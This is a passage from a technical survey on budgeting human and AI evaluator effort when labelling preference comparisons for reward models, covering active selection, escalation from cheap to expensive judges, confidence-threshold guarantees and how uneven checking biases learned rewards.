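In the worked case, suppose the reward model predicts even odds on patches and a 90% chance for one output on chat. A patch comparison provides 0.25 units of information and takes 60 minutes, which is about 0.004 units per minute. A chat comparison provides 0.09 units and takes 1 minute, more than 21 times as much per minute. A team that ranks comparisons by information per minute spends all 6,000 minutes on chat. Collecting more chat labels doesn't change the ranking, because the model's predictions approach the true preference rate of 90% instead of certainty. A patch comparison would rank first only if the model gave one output a chance above 99.6% in every remaining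 chat comparison.

The mistake is to treat all information as interchangeable. Suppose chat verdicts depend on one feature, such as clarity, and patch verdicts on another, such as whether the code works. Then

determinant of H = (0.09 × chat labels) × (0.25 × patch labels)

Without patch labels this is zero, however many chat labels the team buys. Within a budget of 6,000 minutes, the product is largest when each type gets half the time, which pays for 3,000 chat labels and 50 patch labels. The values 0.09 and 0.25 don't affect this split because they only multiply the whole product by a constant. Other designs that cover both features give patches even more time:

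| Aim | Chat labels | Patch labels | Standard error of chat weight | Standard error of patch weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most information per minute | 6,000 | 0 | 0.04 | unlimited |
| Largest determinant (D-optimal) | 3,000 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Smallest sum of the two variances | 1,080 | 82 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Smallest worst variance (G-optimal) | 300 | 95 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

A team that buys one label at a time can still divide by cost, as long as it measures what each label adds to those it already has. For the D-optimal design, the score of a comparison with cost c is

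log[1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z] / c

The term zᵀH⁻¹z is the current variance of the predicted reward difference, and it shrinks as the team measures the features involved. If each feature starts with 0.01 units of information, the team first collects 18 chat labels and then a patch label, even though a patch takes sixty times as much effort to check as a chat comparison.

Real outputs share features, such as whether they follow instructions, which matters for both chat and code. Chat labels measure this with little effort, so the design would reserve patch checks for features that only patches can reveal. A D-optimal design also gives weight to features that rarely matter in use, so a team should either drop those features or choose a design that weights errors by how often each kind of output occurs.

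Quick judgments can also provide information about patch features. If evaluators who skim pick the wrong patch 30% of the time at random, a one-minute skim of an evenly matched pair provides (1 − 2 × 0.3)² × 0.25 = 0.04 units, almost ten times as much per minute as a deep check. But skims can't be used to measure the weight of a bug that evaluators always miss when skimming.

### Tests against random selection

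Several of the experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy implies a reward for each output, based on how much more likely it is to produce that output than the reference model is. Researchers can use the difference between two outputs' implied rewards as the predicted margin.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest support for small margins. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B, sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and used the reward model PairRM in place of human evaluators. Labelling the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt produced a better policy than labelling a random pair, and labelling the pair with the largest margin produced a worse one. The ranking was the same when they selected prompts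 by margin. Adding the 5,000 prompts with the largest margins to the 15,000 with the smallest even made the resulting policy worse.

Even on large-margin pairs, the implied rewards in this experiment predicted PairRM's winner only 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 54% to 55% on small-margin pairs. The researchers suspect that training on the large-margin pairs made the policy overfit to comparisons it was already confident about.

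Yang and colleagues also tested when to use the budget. They divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds of training, always choosing comparisons with small margins, and compared the final policies with GPT-4.

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate judged by PairRM | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |

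Putting more evaluator effort into early rounds worked about as well as spreading it evenly, while putting more into late rounds worked worst with both judges. This makes sense because each round's policy writes the outputs compared in the next round, so a weak start lowers the quality of all later comparisons.

With human labels, Zhao and Jun found that a reward model predicted held-out preferences better when their greedy rule chose its training comparisons than when random selection or any of four other rules did. They used Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a linear reward model on features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and added 50 labels at a time. The D-optimal rule did well early but then improved slowly, while the smallest-margin rule started slowly and caught up. The greedy rule also did best on average when the reward models had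 to pick the best of eight answers, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The smallest-margin rule can fail, as Zhao and Jun showed in a synthetic test with 100 comparisons. Forty of them had small margins and depended on the same combination of features. The rule used most of its labels on those 40 and barely measured other combinations. It settled far fewer comparisons than any other rule, including random selection. Ranking by information per minute fails in a similar way.

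In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got the best results from pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open models, predicted each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and had a large language model judge the chosen pair. They then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on each resulting dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows gains over that model in percentage points, on RewardBench 2 for the reward models and on the average of four benchmarks for the policies.

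| How they chose the pair | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| A likely best answer and a likely worst one (DRTS) | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest gap that the predictions allow (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B as winner and Qwen 3 0.6B as loser, with no judge | 10.0 | 13.7 |

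The researchers treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for policies as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparisons was no better than choosing at random for reward models, and worse for policies. The two rules for choosing comparisons with large gaps did better than random selection for both. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random ones.

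Most of the policy gain came from two benchmarks. DeltaUCB beat random selection by 20 points on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, and by 8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its lead was less than 2 points on school mathematics, and it roughly tied with random selection on following precise instructions. For reward models, the advantage was 6 points, much less than readers might expect from the sixfold saving in labels.

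Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain from active selection over random selection. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using comparisons between the current policy's answers. Their active rule first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest margins. In the harmlessness tests, which combined three models with four judges, active selection had the higher win rate in six of the twelve combinations and random selection in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with random selection and 66% with active selection. With a safety reward model called Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B reached 55% with random selection and 76% with active selection.

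The Gemma result reflects training runs that collapsed. With random selection, the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by almost 10 points on average over three runs, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. Win rates are a poor measure in such cases because the judge that labelled the training data also scored the result. In one run with Beaver, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty answers, but its win rate stayed above 70%.

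Zhou and Biyik tested active selection on 12 simulated robot-control tasks, with a budget of 60 labels and a simulated evaluator that made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons. They combined the information-gain rule with five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Three of the five learned significantly faster than with random comparisons. An ensemble of five networks, which had learned slowly from random comparisons, improved the most. The researchers' own method already learned quickly from random comparisons, and its improvement with active selection was too small to rule out chance. When they replaced information gain with a simpler disagreement rule, active selection no longer helped the two best methods. In a further test with labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the labels well, which the researchers attribute to differences in the workers' preferences.

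### Why the results differ

Yang's and Oh's results conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that picks comparisons with large margins, and Yang and colleagues had already found that such a rule does worse than random selection. Neither experiment shows that random selection does as well as a small-margin rule on a current model.

Large gaps probably helped Melikidze and colleagues because of where the answers came from. When both answers come from the policy itself, a large margin usually marks a difference the policy has already learned. When they come from 30 models of very different ability, a large predicted gap pairs a strong answer with a weak one, and the policy may never have produced anything as good as the strong one. Some of the benefit may then come from imitating better answers rather than from informative verdicts. The fixed pairing of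 a large and a small Qwen model supports this reading, since it involved no judging and gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model. A team that wants a good reward model should therefore be careful with evidence from DPO policies.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern pretrained models have already learned most of what the labels could add, so almost any sample of comparisons is good enough. That would fit the robot experiments, where better learners gained less. It can't be the whole explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that was at least as strong and still saw large differences between rules. The benefit could be even smaller on the best current language models, which are far larger than any of these.

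The evaluator also seems to matter. In Oh's harmlessness tests, active selection was ahead in five of six combinations when the evaluator was Beaver or an older reward model, DeBERTa, but in only one of six when it was the stronger Skywork model or GPT-5-mini. With three runs per combination, this is only a hint that active selection helps more when the evaluator is weak.

Noise in human labels is harder to assess because most of these studies used AI judges or simulated evaluators. A reward model like PairRM gives the same verdict every time, even on a near-tie, while people often contradict their own earlier choices. Small-margin labels from people may therefore be less useful than Yang's experiments imply. Zhao and Jun's gains on human labels are encouraging, but they come from a simple linear model.

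All of these experiments measure effort by the number of labels, as if every label took the same amount of work. Yang and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that some pairs are harder for annotators than others. The Penn Treebank experiment measured hours instead, but it involved no reward model. Counting labels probably makes the small-margin rule look more efficient than it is. If evaluators took twice as long over near-ties as over clear wins, as the drift-diffusion model suggests they might, the rule would have to cut the number of labels by more than half to save any time.

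The extra computing time for active selection matters less when comparisons are expensive to check. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds per round of labelling and training with active selection, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Three extra minutes are hard to justify for labels that cost a few cents, but they matter much less when each label takes an expert an hour.

In the worked case, the team could reasonably set aside a fixed share of time for patches, choosing some at random and the rest with an active selection rule. It can then compare how much each group improves the reward model per hour of checking.

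### Choosing the evaluator

A team can also choose who judges each comparison. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the most accurate evaluator is not always the most informative. They give each evaluator a rationality level β, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.

At β = 0 the evaluator guesses, and at very high values the evaluator picks the better output every time, however small the difference. Perfect choices show which output is better, but not by how much. An evaluator who sometimes makes mistakes also provides information about the size of the difference, because mistakes become rarer as the gap in quality grows.

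Fisher information quantifies the trade-off. One verdict gives β² × p(1 − p) units of information about the reward difference, where p is now that evaluator's chance of picking the better output.

| Reward difference | Chance of picking the better output, β = 1 | Chance of picking the better output, β = 4 | Information, β = 1 | Information, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 60% | 0.25 | 3.8 |
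| 1 | 73% | 98% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 88% | 99.97% | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The more rational evaluator is about fifteen times as informative on a near-tie, but the less rational one is about twenty times as informative when the rewards differ by 2, because the more rational one makes almost no mistakes to learn from. Information is highest when β times the reward difference is about 2.4, where the evaluator is right about 92% of the time.

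The best evaluator therefore changes during training. Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 evaluators, with β ranging from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. At each step, the algorithm chose the evaluator whose answer was expected to improve its estimates most. Over 100 runs of 100 comparisons, this gave more accurate estimates than always asking the most rational evaluator or choosing one at random. The algorithm favoured highly rational evaluators at first, while learning which features made a restaurant better, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

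The simulation did not account for what evaluators cost. Less careful evaluators are often cheaper in practice, which would strengthen the case for using them. But the method assumes that the team knows each evaluator's β and that mistakes become rarer as the reward difference grows. Someone who skims two patches and overlooks a bug will pick the wrong one whether the bug misplaces a comma or deletes the user's files. The algorithm would treat those choices as evidence about the size of the reward difference and produce a wrong estimate with high confidence. Less rational evaluators are therefore better suited to judging the tone or clarity of a reply than to finding hidden bugs.

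## When should a comparison go from a cheap judge to an expensive one?

Escalation means passing a comparison that a cheap evaluator has already judged to a more expensive one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A cheap evaluator gives a verdict.
2. The system calculates a score for how far to trust that verdict, such as an estimated probability that it is right.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the cheap verdict stands.
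4. If it doesn't, an expensive evaluator judges the comparison and the new verdict replaces the old one.

### The break-even point

Whether a comparison is worth escalating depends on how much the second verdict is likely to improve on the first. Let e₁ be the chance that the cheap verdict is wrong, e₂ the chance that the expensive one would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong label and c the cost of the expensive check. Escalation pays when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost:

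(e₁ − e₂) × L > c

Suppose the team in the worked case would spend 300 minutes to avoid one wrong patch label, and a deep check takes 60 minutes. If deep checks are never wrong, the team should escalate any skim with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If deep checks are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 25%. When two poems are equally good, the cheap and expensive judges each have about a 50% chance of being wrong, so escalating gains nothing, however unsure the cheap judge is.

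When a verdict is between two outputs, a check that costs more than half of L is never worthwhile. The verdict's chance of being wrong need not exceed 50%, because the team could record the opposite verdict instead. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same reasoning to content moderation, where a second model estimates the chance that a language model's decision is right and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. In its experiments, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so a review is worthwhile only when the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. That can happen when there are many categories, but not in a choice between two outputs.

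A team with a fixed budget doesn't need to know L. It can rank comparisons by (e₁ − e₂)/c and escalate from the top until the budget runs out. If the last patch the budget covers takes 60 minutes to check and has a 30% chance of a wrong skim, the team is in effect spending 200 minutes per corrected label (60/0.3).

Running a cheap judge first adds a cost to every comparison, but often a tiny one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that outputs only a verdict and its probabilities, without written reasoning. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, 277 times less than GPT-6, and was 1.7 points less accurate over 4,850 public judgments. Running this judge first saves money over sending every comparison to GPT-6, unless more than 99.6% of comparisons end up going to GPT-6 anyway.

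### From a reward model to a reasoning judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested escalation from a cheap AI judge to an expensive one. The cheap judge was a reward model that reads both answers together and predicts the difference in their rewards. They built it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on 6,766 human comparisons. The expensive judge was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict.

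The trust score measures how unfamiliar a pair is:

u = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the pair's list of features, λ is a constant, and Σ is the inverse of the information from the training comparisons. The term φᵀΣφ is the same kind of variance that a D-optimal design uses to choose labels, and it grows as pairs become less like the training data. The researchers ignored uncertainty that comes only from a near-even prediction, because more reasoning can't settle a real difference of taste.

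They ran the system on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons that tests whether a reward model can judge content without being swayed by style, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, most uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
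| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

With 44% of calls, escalation by uncertainty captured about 70% of the improvement available from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose by about 32 points on the escalated pairs, compared with about 21 on random pairs. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge, so comparing the methods by number of calls overstates the advantage of escalating by uncertainty. In the same 3,007 seconds, random escalation would have reached roughly 78.5% accuracy, which reduces that advantage from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

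The reward model still made many errors on the pairs it kept, and DeepSeek-R1 would have been about 11 points more accurate on them. The problem was worst on the benchmark's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer. The reward model alone was right on 44.9% of these, which is worse than guessing. Escalating 44% of all pairs raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 65.3%, still far below the 78.9% that DeepSeek-R1 reached when it judged every pair.

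On easier material, the expensive judge alone was no more accurate than the cheap one. For the ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench, the reward model alone scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 95.5%, while escalating only the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 98.3%. Each evaluator evidently avoided some of the other's mistakes, so sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 would have cost more and been less accurate than escalating selectively.

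Escalation improved the verdicts more than it improved the model trained on them. Xu and colleagues had a policy write four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts and trained it on the reward differences between them. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, the policy's win rate rose from 24.5% before training to 28.1% with the reward model alone. Escalating 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 based on uncertainty raised it to 29.8%, while escalating about as many at random gave 28.5%. However, escalating 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, lower than with no escalation. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts are unlikely to have made training worse, so results on this benchmark probably vary by a percentage point or more from run to run, which is about the size of the advantage from escalation.

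### A threshold that guarantees agreement

Xu's system needs someone to choose a threshold by trial. A more principled way is to decide how often accepted verdicts may be wrong and derive the threshold from that. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this with a few hundred comparisons that people have already labelled:

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 99.9% confidence, and take the labelled comparisons on which the judge is at least that confident.
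2. Count how often the judge disagrees with the human label on them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck in a small sample.
4. Lower the threshold a little and repeat. Keep the last threshold before the upper limit exceeds the permitted rate.

Suppose the team permits up to 10% disagreement and wants to be 90% sure that the true rate is no higher. At some threshold, the judge is confident about 200 labelled comparisons and disagrees with people on 14 of them, or 7%. The 90% upper confidence limit is just under 10%, so the threshold passes, but it would fail with 15 disagreements.

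A cascade applies this to several judges in turn. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, passed its low-confidence comparisons to GPT-3.5, and passed what remained to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 on its own agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade succeeded in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts.

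The method works with any reasonable confidence score, but a poor score leaves more comparisons undecided. Asking a judge how confident it is works badly. On one dataset, GPT-4 had a 55% chance of stating higher confidence in a correct verdict than in a wrong one, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Showing the judge examples of five people's choices, one person at a time, and averaging its five answers raised this to 72%.

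Setting the threshold on human labels is more reliable than taking a judge's probabilities at face value. In one test on Chatbot Arena, accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a stated probability above 85% achieved 85% agreement in only one run in a thousand. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) found that this method never met its target on two other datasets, and that training a model to estimate confidence made the cascade more reliable. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee to choices among several outputs by first narrowing them to a shortlist.

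The savings depend heavily on the target level of agreement. With a target of 80%, a cascade that queried each judge once cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and decided 78% of comparisons. With a target of 85%, it cost 66% as much and decided 61%, so each verdict cost slightly more than one from GPT-4. A human label is also worth least on the comparisons the cascade leaves undecided, because people agree less about them. In a sample that several people judged, an average of 82% of them sided with the majority on undecided comparisons, compared with 90% on decided ones.

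The guarantee covers agreement with the people who supplied the labels, so if they skimmed, it covers agreement with people who skim. For code patches, the team would want to set the threshold using deep checks, but 500 of those would take 500 hours. With the 50 deep checks in the mixed plan, the team could guarantee 90% agreement only if at most one of them reversed the verdict from a skim.

### From an AI judge to a person

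When the expensive evaluator is a person, a system can try to predict which comparisons are worth paying someone to label. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a router called HyPER for this. The paper trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if people labelled some comparisons in its training data and an AI judge labelled the rest. HyPER then searches for the mix with the best predicted performance. The predictor is trained on MultiPref, which has both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons.

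Reward models trained on the chosen mix did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels, and 2% to 3% better at picking the best of several answers. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. This fits the break-even condition, which depends on the gap between the two evaluators' error rates, because that gap may be smaller for comparisons that are hard for both than for those of moderate difficulty.

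*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) directed human labels to comparisons that GPT-4o had probably mislabelled. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then sorted the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's choice, treating weak agreement or disagreement as a sign of a mistake. The system automatically reversed the labels with the strongest disagreement, and people labelled the next most doubtful group. The researchers then retrained the reward model and repeated the process several times.

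On a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained on the corrected labels won 58% of comparisons with the starting model on the first dataset and 62% on the second, compared with 56% and 60% for policies trained on entirely human labels. The researchers suggest that their method filtered out some noisy human labels.

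These gains came only partly from choosing the right comparisons. The system also left many doubtful AI labels out of training and counted each human label four times. Without these two steps, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy on the first dataset from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few thousand corrections have little influence on a reward model still learning from a much larger number of uncorrected mistakes. A team that escalates a small share of comparisons should therefore give the new labels more weight or remove the AI labels it trusts least.

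If an AI judge reasons before it answers, the system can also use that reasoning to decide when to escalate. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* (2026) monitors the reasoning step by step and sends the item to a person as soon as the judge seems likely to reach a verdict that people would dispute. The method was designed for labelling generated images, and it improved accuracy for a fixed amount of human labelling. Stopping the judge early also saves computation, though this matters little when a person's time costs far more.

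Liu and colleagues used human checks to guide AI judges as well as to correct them. The first stage of their Skywork pipeline ran for eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons. In each round, they tested the current reward model on human-verified comparisons and retrieved similar ones from a large unverified pool. They retrieved eight for each comparison the reward model got wrong, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each one it got right with probability p, so a correct prediction with probability 70% led to three. A group of language models then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-verified examples in their instructions. One human check could therefore improve the labels of several comparisons that no person saw.

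The second stage covered tens of millions of comparisons without further human labels. Comparisons kept their existing labels if the reward model agreed with them, and the language models judged the rest again. A separate reward model trained only on human-verified data filtered the data further. Without such curation, 12 million extra comparisons had added almost nothing. In a test of the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human checks raised it by 2.3.

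### What a deep check should consist of

An expensive evaluator helps only if it finds something the cheap one missed, and more careful reading may not be enough. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons in different ways, and most of the value of these checks came from the tools and instructions. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they followed the full Skywork protocol, which includes searches and code tests.

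Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave similar tools to AI judges. A language model first decided whether a web search or running code would help, and the system fell back on an ordinary judge if neither would. The results depended on the material:

| Material | Ordinary judge | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple instructions | 63% | 81% |
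| Long factual answers, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |
| Simple programming problems | above 97% | up to 9 points lower |

Running code made the largest difference on hard programming problems. Ordinary judges preferred the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The wrong programs came from GPT-4, and the researchers suspect that AI judges favour text like their own. On simple problems, judges were already nearly always right, and errors in the testing process may have introduced mistakes.

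On long factual answers, better instructions improved the judge's accuracy almost as much as web search did. The detailed instructions told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two, which alone raised accuracy from 63% to 78%. On difficult mathematics, tools helped some judges, but a judge with the detailed instructions and no tools beat every judge that had tools. When Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the tool-using system's mistakes on unrelated material, they found that it had picked the wrong tool in nine. Teams should therefore try cheap changes to the judge's instructions before paying for tools.

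Running tools only when the first judgment is uncertain would avoid some of the harm on easy comparisons. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this approach to check whether single answers are correct. If the first judgment is uncertain, the judge searches the web and judges again. If the second is also uncertain, it flags the answer for human review.

Spending more on verification can lower accuracy. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of checking the steps of an AI agent's work, such as self-criticism, majority voting over several attempts, and debate between two models. The most expensive method cost up to 53 times as much as doing the step without a check. Accuracy did not rise steadily with cost, and redundant checks sometimes introduced new mistakes. On instruction-following, coding and mathematics tasks, most methods left well over half of the original outputs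 unchanged, which means that much of the spending produced no corrections.

Ro and colleagues trained a model to choose a checking method for each task by

utility = gain in accuracy − λ × cost

where λ is the accuracy the user would give up to save one unit of cost. This is the break-even condition applied to several kinds of check at once. Checking the most error-prone steps this way raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over no checking, and cost 26% less than a method that searched for good combinations by trial. Their tests covered agents' work rather than comparisons, but the same formula could help a team decide whether a patch needs a few standard tests or an hour with an expert.

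In a deep check, the judge must also decide what to look at next and when to stop. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to make these decisions when verifying tasks that an AI agent has done on a computer. The judge lists conditions that the finished task must meet. If the recorded screenshots don't settle them, a second model, the probe, inspects the computer and reports back. In one example, the task was to put notes on every slide of a presentation, so finding one slide without notes was enough to establish failure. An untrained judge asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict.

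The training reward was higher for a correct verdict if the judge reached it without the probe, and the penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if the judge hadn't used the probe. Failing to reach a verdict received the lowest reward. The judge therefore learned to look further only when it didn't have enough evidence. It also learned to request more specific checks. In one case it named the menu that contained a setting, and the probe found the setting in two steps. Without the location, the probe stopped after nine steps without finding it.

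Averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge matched the true outcome 74% of the time. Untrained judges were right 68% to 70% of the time, whether they used a 4-billion-parameter model or GPT-5.4. The trained judge also used about half as many probe tokens as GPT-5.4. On desktop tasks, however, the trained judge scored 82.0% and untrained GPT-5.4 scored 81.9%, so the trained judge's lead over GPT-5.4 came from the mobile and web tasks.

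On desktop tasks, the trained judge scored 74% with no probing and 82% with up to two rounds, and most of the gain came from the first round. When Wang and colleagues used the trained judge's verdicts to train an agent, the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. With an untrained judge's verdicts, it rose to 45.7%. A tester comparing two patches could similarly save time by starting with the test most likely to distinguish them and stopping if only one patch corrupts a file.

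### Errors made with confidence

The main objection to escalating only doubtful verdicts is that it misses the mistakes a cheap judge makes with confidence. The evidence largely supports this. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the judge's confidence was a weaker guide to correctness on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, because the judge was often confidently wrong. Xu's reward model kept many pairs that DeepSeek-R1 would have judged correctly, rather than escalating them. An ordinary judge that prefers the wrong program more than half the time is also unlikely to be unsure.

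A guaranteed error rate limits the number of wrong verdicts but doesn't prevent them from being concentrated in one kind of case. If a team accepts 600 verdicts with a guarantee of 90% agreement, up to 60 can be wrong, and all 60 may involve the same kind of bug. Measuring unfamiliarity, as Xu's system does, won't help if the bug appears in code that looks like the training data.

In the earlier example with traps, shared errors account for 120 of the 180 wrong labels among 600 skims. If evaluators are confident about the traps, a team that uses its 50 deep checks on the least certain skims might correct 25 labels, none of them traps. Fifty random checks would correct only about 15 labels, including about ten traps. The first plan corrects more labels but leaves the team unaware of its largest source of error.

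The remedy is to check some confident verdicts as well, chosen at random. The team could spend 30 deep checks on the least certain skims and 20 on a random sample of the rest. It would correct about 21 labels, nearly as many as with pure escalation, and would have a 99% chance of finding at least one trap. In general, if a share e of the confident verdicts is wrong, the chance that n random checks reveal at least one error is

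1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Rare problems are much harder to find this way. If traps made up only 2% of comparisons, 20 random checks would find none about two times in three. Sampling each group of patches separately, as in Li's system, can make rare problems easier to find.

Random checks also give every comparison some chance of a deep check, which is required for correcting an overall win rate with inverse-probability weighting. Under the square-root rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the team would check doubtful skims that are wrong 25% of the time five times as often as confident ones that are wrong 1% of the time.

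There is less evidence on how large the random share should be. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues asked people to check a sample of the AI labels that their reward model agreed with most strongly. The sample was less than 0.1% of the data. If people had often disagreed with those labels, that would have shown that GPT-4o had misunderstood the task. This never happened, so their experiments don't show how well the safeguard works, and such a small sample would probably miss a narrow error. In Li's monitoring experiments, a minimum checking rate of 2% missed most of the declines that the cheap judge couldn't detect. A team that doesn't yet know where its cheap judge fails should start with a larger share and reduce it for groups in which deep checks keep confirming the cheap judge's verdicts.

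## How does uneven checking bias the reward model?

A reward model is biased if its scores would stay wrong however many more comparisons the team collected in the same way. Uneven checking can cause this in three ways:

- Quick judgments get some kinds of comparison consistently wrong, and the reward model learns from those labels.
- The rule for choosing what to check makes some kinds of comparison too common or too rare in the training set.
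- The team drops comparisons that take too long to settle, and these differ from the ones it keeps.

A reward model can therefore be biased even if every label in its training set is correct.

### Consistent errors in quick labels

Suppose evaluators compare a correct patch with one that is polished but broken. When they check deeply, they prefer the correct patch 90% of the time. When they judge quickly, they prefer it only 40% of the time, because polish is easier to see than a bug. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward difference between the patches is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A reward model trained only on quick judgments learns a difference of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so it scores the broken patch higher.

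Now the team deeply checks a random 20% of these pairs, replaces the quick labels on them, and trains on everything. The correct patch wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the pooled labels, so the fitted reward difference is zero.

| Share of pairs deeply checked | Labels favouring the correct patch | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 |
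| 80% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

With fewer than 20% of pairs checked, the reward model still prefers the broken patch. Giving the deep checks more weight helps only partly. If the team checks 20% of pairs and counts each deep check four times, as RLTHF did with human labels, the correct patch gets 65% of the weighted labels and its reward is 0.62 higher than the broken patch's.

A rate of 40% is realistic for hard code. When Findeis and colleagues tested ordinary AI judges on such code, the judges usually preferred the wrong program. The researchers suggest that an evaluator who can't follow the code may judge by features such as style instead.

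People make similar mistakes. *SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated code that calls web services, compared human judgments with the results of running the code. When asked broadly whether the code would run, annotators matched the actual result 55% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.05 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The two annotators agreed closely with each other, so a second opinion would not have exposed the problem. When they judged three specific elements of the code, their kappa with the automatic metric was 0.90. A team could try asking narrower questions before adding more deep checks.

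### Why more labels do not help

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the Bradley-Terry model to work out how a consistent error gets into the rewards. They are interested in evaluators whose preferences change under stress, but the derivation applies to any condition that pushes verdicts in one direction. Let p₀ be the chance of preferring output A under normal conditions, f the share of judgments made under the altered conditions, and δ the change in preference that those conditions cause. The preference rate in the data is then

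p = p₀ + f·δ

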